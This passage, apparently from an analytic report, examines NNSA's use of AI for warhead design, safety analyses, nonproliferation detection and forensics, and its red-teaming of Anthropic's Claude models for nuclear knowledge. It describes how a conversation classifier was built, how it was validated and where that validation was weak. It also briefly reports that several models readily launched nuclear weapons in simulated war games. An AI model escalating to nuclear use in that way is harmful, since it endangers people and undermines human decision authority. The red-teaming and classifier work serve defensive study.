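NNSA flight-tests real weapons mainly to collect data on reliability, accuracy and performance "under operationally representative conditions", according to its *Joint Test Assembly Flight Tests* (2018). Aires Tide did not have to meet that standard because Sandia built it as a concept demonstrator, not for production.

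Dropping an instrumented shell cannot show whether a warhead would explode as intended, stay safe in an accident or still work after decades in storage. Even if the design process were fast, engineers would need a long time to establish confidence in the result without nuclear explosive tests. Williams argues that the vehicle matters mainly because its method could benefit future systems. That is plausible for test vehicles and non-nuclear parts, but Aires Tide provides little evidence about the nuclear parts of a warhead.

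### Weapons design and decisions to use weapons

In his September essay, Williams acknowledges that people are uneasy about AI and nuclear weapons, and mentions reports that several models readily launched them in simulated war games. He replies that designing and building warheads is separate from deciding to use them, a decision only the president can make. He writes that AI can support human experts but never replace them or their accountability.

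NNSA's use of AI is separate from the control of nuclear weapons in several ways. NNSA makes the warheads, the military operates the missiles and aircraft, and the computers that run o3 are isolated. A model that works out where to put a sensor has no means of ordering an attack. Herbert Lin, a nuclear policy scholar at Stanford, says nobody in government is proposing to let AI launch weapons. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, he describes a range of possible uses, from checking the grammar of policy memos to launching weapons, with many in between.

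Those intermediate uses complicate Williams's argument, because AI can influence a decision without making it. The Genesis Mission's challenge on threat assessment, for example, calls for an AI system to help detect and respond to a nuclear or radiological attack. If the system wrongly identified an attack or its source, a president could make a terrible decision while remaining formally in charge. Lin warns that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". Design work influences decisions less directly, by determining which weapons a president can choose from and how much confidence officials have in them.

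Using AI may also reduce how much judgment human experts exercise. The Aires Tide engineers set the goals and chose among the results, but the AI selected which options to show them. They could guard against this by examining some of the designs it rejected. A loss of skill would be harder to make up for. Junior scientists have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI is now taking over, and without that experience they may not know when to disagree with the AI's results. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of Los Alamos's AI office, told Vox that the laboratory needs "to be intentional" about training the next generation.

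Williams is right that using AI to design weapons does not give it control of them, but the two activities are still connected. The safeguards for design need to cover the advice that reaches decision-makers as well as the authority to launch.

### Deterrence and arms racing

Williams wants AI to help NNSA produce new kinds of weapons quickly. He points out that the B61-12 bomb program began in 2008 and finished its last unit in 2024. The agency's new rapid capabilities team aims to cut the time to field a weapon from ten years or more to less than five, and to provide two new capabilities by 2028.

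He argues that deterrence depends on having a believable response to each kind of attack. If a rival developed a small nuclear weapon for use in a regional war, it might doubt that the United States would answer with a much larger one. A weapon suited to the situation would make the threat of retaliation more credible. If the United States could produce that weapon quickly, the rival would gain little by developing its own. Fast production might also allow a smaller arsenal, since the country would not need to build weapons in advance for every possible threat.

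Williams therefore writes that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race. He told the symposium that the United States paused its modernization after the Cold War, while its rivals declined to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. On this view, American restraint has already failed to persuade others to do the same.

The opposing argument is that rivals will respond to what the United States can do, whatever it intends. A Russian or Chinese planner who sees the United States preparing to field new warheads in under five years has reason to speed up too. Williams justifies the American program as a response to the growth of foreign arsenals, and foreign officials can justify their own programs the same way. Critics of low-yield weapons also argue that leaders may be more willing to use them, which could start an exchange that escalates.

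A capabilities race is also hard to distinguish from an arms race when the capabilities are weapons. In his speech, Williams said the best way to deter adversaries was to deliver capabilities "at a pace that our enemies cannot hope to match". *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA requested $499 million for rapid and advanced capabilities in fiscal 2027, up from $305 million, and that the agency's documents contain hints of three novel weapon designs. NNSA has also studied the environmental effects of making up to 205 plutonium pits a year at its two sites, though national policy is still to make 80 a year.

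Neither side can prove its case in advance, because the answer depends on how foreign governments react. NNSA plans both to develop the ability to make new weapons and to add new weapons to the US arsenal. Adding weapons seems to carry a greater risk of an arms race than only developing the ability to make them.

AI still plays a small part in speeding up production. Williams's own example is the B61-13 bomb, the first of which NNSA completed almost a year ahead of schedule. He credits managers who accepted more risk to the program and staff who worked with urgency. AI would matter more if it could also speed up plutonium production and certification, neither of which was part of Aires Tide.

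### Safety analyses for hazardous plants

People also disagree about the Genesis Mission's plan to have language models draft safety analyses. The Energy Department describes this as "removing red tape". A safety analysis sets out what could go wrong at a facility, how bad the consequences would be and which controls prevent them.

Supporters can make a good case for AI here. The documents are long and repetitive, and engineers may spend more time formatting them than thinking about hazards. A model can search thousands of pages of old analyses, find the rules that apply and detect contradictions between sections. Delays can also endanger workers, who may have to stay in an aging building while its replacement awaits approval.

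Guerra and Khlaaf oppose a similar use of language models in civil nuclear power, where companies hope that models trained on old licensing files will write drafts for engineers to review. They make their case in a report on nuclear regulation for the AI Now Institute, a research organization that is often critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf, the institute's head AI scientist, has also objected to Energy Department slides on the subject. She told 404 Media that the plans included "the elimination of human intervention", according to the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

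The Genesis challenge keeps experts in charge, so her criticism of those slides does not apply to it directly, but a deeper objection does. Engineers discover hazards partly by writing the analysis, because they have to work out how each accident could happen. If a model writes the first draft from old documents, it will tend to list the same hazards they do. A reviewer may not notice that a new hazard is missing, which is harder to catch than a false statement because there is nothing on the page to check.

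Outside review is also weaker for weapons plants than for commercial reactors, which the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses. The Energy Department regulates nuclear safety at its own weapons sites, and the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can make recommendations but can't enforce them. The department therefore decides whether the AI-assisted analyses are good enough while also wanting faster production.

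The department could test the idea before relying on it. Engineers could give a model the records of facilities where they already know the hazards, remove some of those hazards from the files, and count how many the model and its reviewers miss. They could then compare the result with analyses that people wrote unaided. Until the department publishes such a test, it would be safer for engineers to identify the hazards first and then use the model to search the rules, check for contradictions and suggest anything they have overlooked.

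## AI for nonproliferation, counterterrorism and checking public chatbots

Three of the Genesis Mission's challenges would apply AI to nuclear threats from foreign governments and terrorists. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* warns that AI could also help adversaries acquire nuclear weapons or hide a weapons program. NNSA therefore wants to use AI to find threats and also tests whether public AI models create new ones.

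### Finding hidden weapons programs

In the challenge on safeguarding nuclear materials, AI models would search satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data for anomalies in near real time. The government data could include trade records, since NNSA plans about 10,000 technical reviews of export license applications in 2027. A new building at a nuclear site might mean little by itself, but more if a company linked to the site had just ordered uranium enrichment equipment. An analyst would receive a package of evidence with a confidence score, and officials could use it in diplomacy or enforcement.

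The Department of Energy argues that people can't keep up with the volume of data, and that the growth of civilian nuclear power will give them more to monitor. That is a good reason to automate the first search, but real cases are very rare, which makes this difficult.

Suppose that a detector examines a million cases, of which 10 are real. It catches 95 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest:

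| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases (10) | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Innocent cases (999,990) | about 1,000 | about 999,000 |

The detector labels 99.9 percent of cases correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. If an analyst needed a day to check each alarm, the false ones would take about four years of work. After hundreds of false alarms, the analyst might also dismiss a real one.

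Such a detector could still be valuable because it reduces a million cases to about a thousand. If a second check using different evidence also caught 95 percent of real cases and flagged only 1 percent of innocent ones, it would leave about 10 false alarms and 9 true ones. This is a strong argument for combining several kinds of data, but it holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. Building a civilian reactor could look suspicious in both satellite images and trade records, so a second check would not help much in that case.

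The error rates are also hard to measure because there have been too few secret weapons programs to train or test a detector on. Developers would have to add simulated cases. A government running a secret program would also try to avoid the patterns that exposed earlier ones.

### Responding to an alarm

The second challenge is for the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), the scientists and technicians NNSA sends to nuclear and radiological emergencies. The department writes that NEST now relies on manual review and "static AI models" that cannot adapt well enough as new data arrive. It does not name the models or give their error rates.

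The planned system would combine readings from radiation and environmental sensors with simulations and intelligence reports. It would give emergency staff scenarios of what might happen next, with estimates of risk and uncertainty. Some of the computing would run on equipment near the scene. The department expects the system to cut the time between detection and response from days to hours and to reduce false alarms.

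A real threat is more likely here than in a routine search because something has already raised concern. But many radiation alarms have innocent causes, such as a patient's medical treatment or naturally radioactive cargo. A system that misclassified one of these as an attack could cause a needless evacuation.

The department also wants the system to be "continuously learning", but does not specify whether the model itself would change or the system would only take in new readings. If the model changed during an emergency, the version giving advice would no longer be the one staff had tested. It would be safer to keep the model fixed between tests while the system takes in new readings.

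### Tracing material to its source

In the third challenge, AI would help with nuclear forensics, which traces recovered material or the debris of an explosion to its source. The AI would use images of the sample, the shapes of its particles and its spectra, which reveal what it contains, to infer how and where the material was made. Livermore's fusion team similarly worked backward from measurements to the flaws in each shot. The AI would give specialists a likely origin and, if there was a device, help them reconstruct it. Portable tools would give a first assessment on site. The department says all this would remove delays of several days in processing samples.

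False alarms matter less in forensics, because there are few samples and experts examine each one. The main problem is a shortage of reference data. Analysts can trace a material to its source only if they have something to compare its signature with, although the department writes that every nuclear material has a signature and that its origin can be "positively determined". If the true source is missing from the reference library, a model that always picks the closest match will be wrong, so a safe tool would have to be able to report that nothing matches. Different production methods may also leave similar traces.

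The department acknowledges part of this by listing libraries of samples with verified origins among the things it still has to build. It says that tracing material quickly will deter attacks because it would lead to "decisive American retribution", but a false match could direct that retribution at the wrong country.

### What is in use and what experts advise

The three AI systems are still plans. The 2027 budget request mostly describes more conventional tools already in use, such as aircraft that measure radiation and satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions. It would also pay for demonstrations of new ways to detect foreign weapons production and for faster forensics.

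The laboratories' experts have been more cautious than the Genesis plans. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the views of 15 of them on how NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security should use AI. This office works with other countries to protect nuclear material and facilities. Most of the 15 gave priority to monitoring the physical security of sites, and cybersecurity had similar support. Many also wanted better ways to detect insiders who might steal material or damage a plant. The 2014 sabotage of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium showed the limits of badge records and security cameras.

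The experts wanted AI to support human decisions and advised starting with small pilot projects. One expert had led a test of commercial video software against simulated break-ins at a guarded perimeter, and found it hard to compare products fairly because a test has to measure both the intruders they detect and the false alarms they raise. Baweja and colleagues do not give the products' scores. Another expert suggested comparing AI's performance with people's to find out where it helps and where it might make security worse.

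Some experts would use language models to summarize incident reports or write training exercises, but one saw "no clear use case for LLMs at this point", and several worried about false information. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the objection about use cases may be out of date. Some experts also advised against extensive training for foreign partners until AI was in operational use, which suggests there was little such use in 2025. The paper's survey of 15 people is a useful guide to what specialists want, but it can't show how well any system works.

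### Confidence scores and the "oracle" problem

Herbert Lin's warning that people treat AI as an oracle applies most directly to these systems. According to Scientific American, he was particularly concerned about using AI to evaluate actual or potential attacks. The department's plans include confidence scores, audit logs and human approval, which would each reduce the risk somewhat.

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the cases scored at 90 percent turn out to be real. A detector trained on equal numbers of real and innocent cases could give high scores to alarms that are nearly all false, because real cases are much rarer in practice. Developers can correct for this if they know how rare, but nobody knows how many secret weapons programs exist.

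Audit logs record what the system did. They help investigators find mistakes later but are of little use to an official who has to decide within an hour.

Human approval is the best protection of the three if the official has enough time and an independent check on the AI, such as the raw readings or a separate team's analysis. This is harder to ensure because the department also wants faster responses and plans to strengthen deterrence by "embedding AI into critical decision loops". The department does not say what evidence the approving official would see. NNSA already runs emergency exercises, so it could plant wrong AI assessments in some of them and count how often staff notice.

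### Testing public AI models for nuclear knowledge

NNSA also tests whether public AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In April 2024 it began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Experts red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it fail, in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. NNSA and Anthropic have not published their findings.

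These tests require people with access to classified information. A chatbot's answer may look alarming but be wrong, or look harmless but reveal a difficult step. Only someone who knows the correct answer can tell, and much of that knowledge is classified, so an AI company can't make this judgment alone. NNSA must also be careful what it tells the company, because confirming that an answer is correct could itself reveal a secret.

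President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, October 2024) formally directed NNSA to lead the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk (Department of Energy, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024).

President Trump replaced that memorandum on June 5, 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Three days earlier he had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models, but this concerns their cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). NNSA's testing role therefore needs a basis other than the 2024 memorandum. The agency's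 2027 budget request, which predates the change, shows that it intended to continue the work, and includes developing and retaining experts who can evaluate frontier models' nuclear and radiological knowledge.

### The classifier built with Anthropic

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic describes how they made it:

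1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that it could share with the company.
2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts based on examples from NNSA, some concerning and some harmless.
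4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts meant that NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and did not flag any harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures make it possible to work out the mix of prompts. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so:

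share of concerning prompts = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

In real traffic, by contrast, hardly any conversations are about building a nuclear weapon, so the 96.2 percent figure is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use. The false alarm rate matters much more.

Zero false alarms is an encouraging result, but the sample was small. Anthropic and NNSA validated the system with more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published percentages come from about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By a standard statistical rule, finding no false alarms in 80 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 ÷ 80, or nearly 4 percent, which would mean wrongly flagging almost 4,000 of every 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but showing this would require a much larger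 test.

The prompts may also have been too easy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used artificial prompts to both train and test the classifier. Unless the final test used new prompts, the results probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. The test also could not reveal dangers missing from NNSA's list, because the prompts were based on the agency's own examples.

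By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons in the news during events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. It apparently worked as the second check does in the example of the million cases.

The classifier also caught concerning prompts from Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a test on prepared prompts, although the red team were staff imitating dangerous users. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real conversations but has not published how many it flagged or how many of those flags were correct. The company planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but adoption would be voluntary.

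### The dispute with Anthropic in 2026

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Defense Department had demanded unrestricted use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to employ weapons without human involvement. The dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack, according to a Washington Post account that Salem cites. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

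Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban. She wrote that the government's actions appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", FedScoop reported. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for many agencies, then restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status. On August 27 the judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). The government has to withdraw the directives that blacklisted Anthropic, TechSpot reported. Related lawsuits were still pending and the government could appeal, according to *US judge's forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* (Whitford, 2026).

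It is unclear whether the dispute interrupted NNSA's testing. The ban was in effect for only about four weeks, and Trump had given agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products, so NNSA may not have had to stop. The agency has not since announced the outcome of the department's review or any new tests of Claude.

Anthropic could keep using the classifier during the ban because it runs on the company's own systems. But without NNSA, the company can't check newer and more capable models against classified knowledge or learn which new warning signs to look for. The court rulings removed the ban, but NNSA can still choose whether to continue the partnership.
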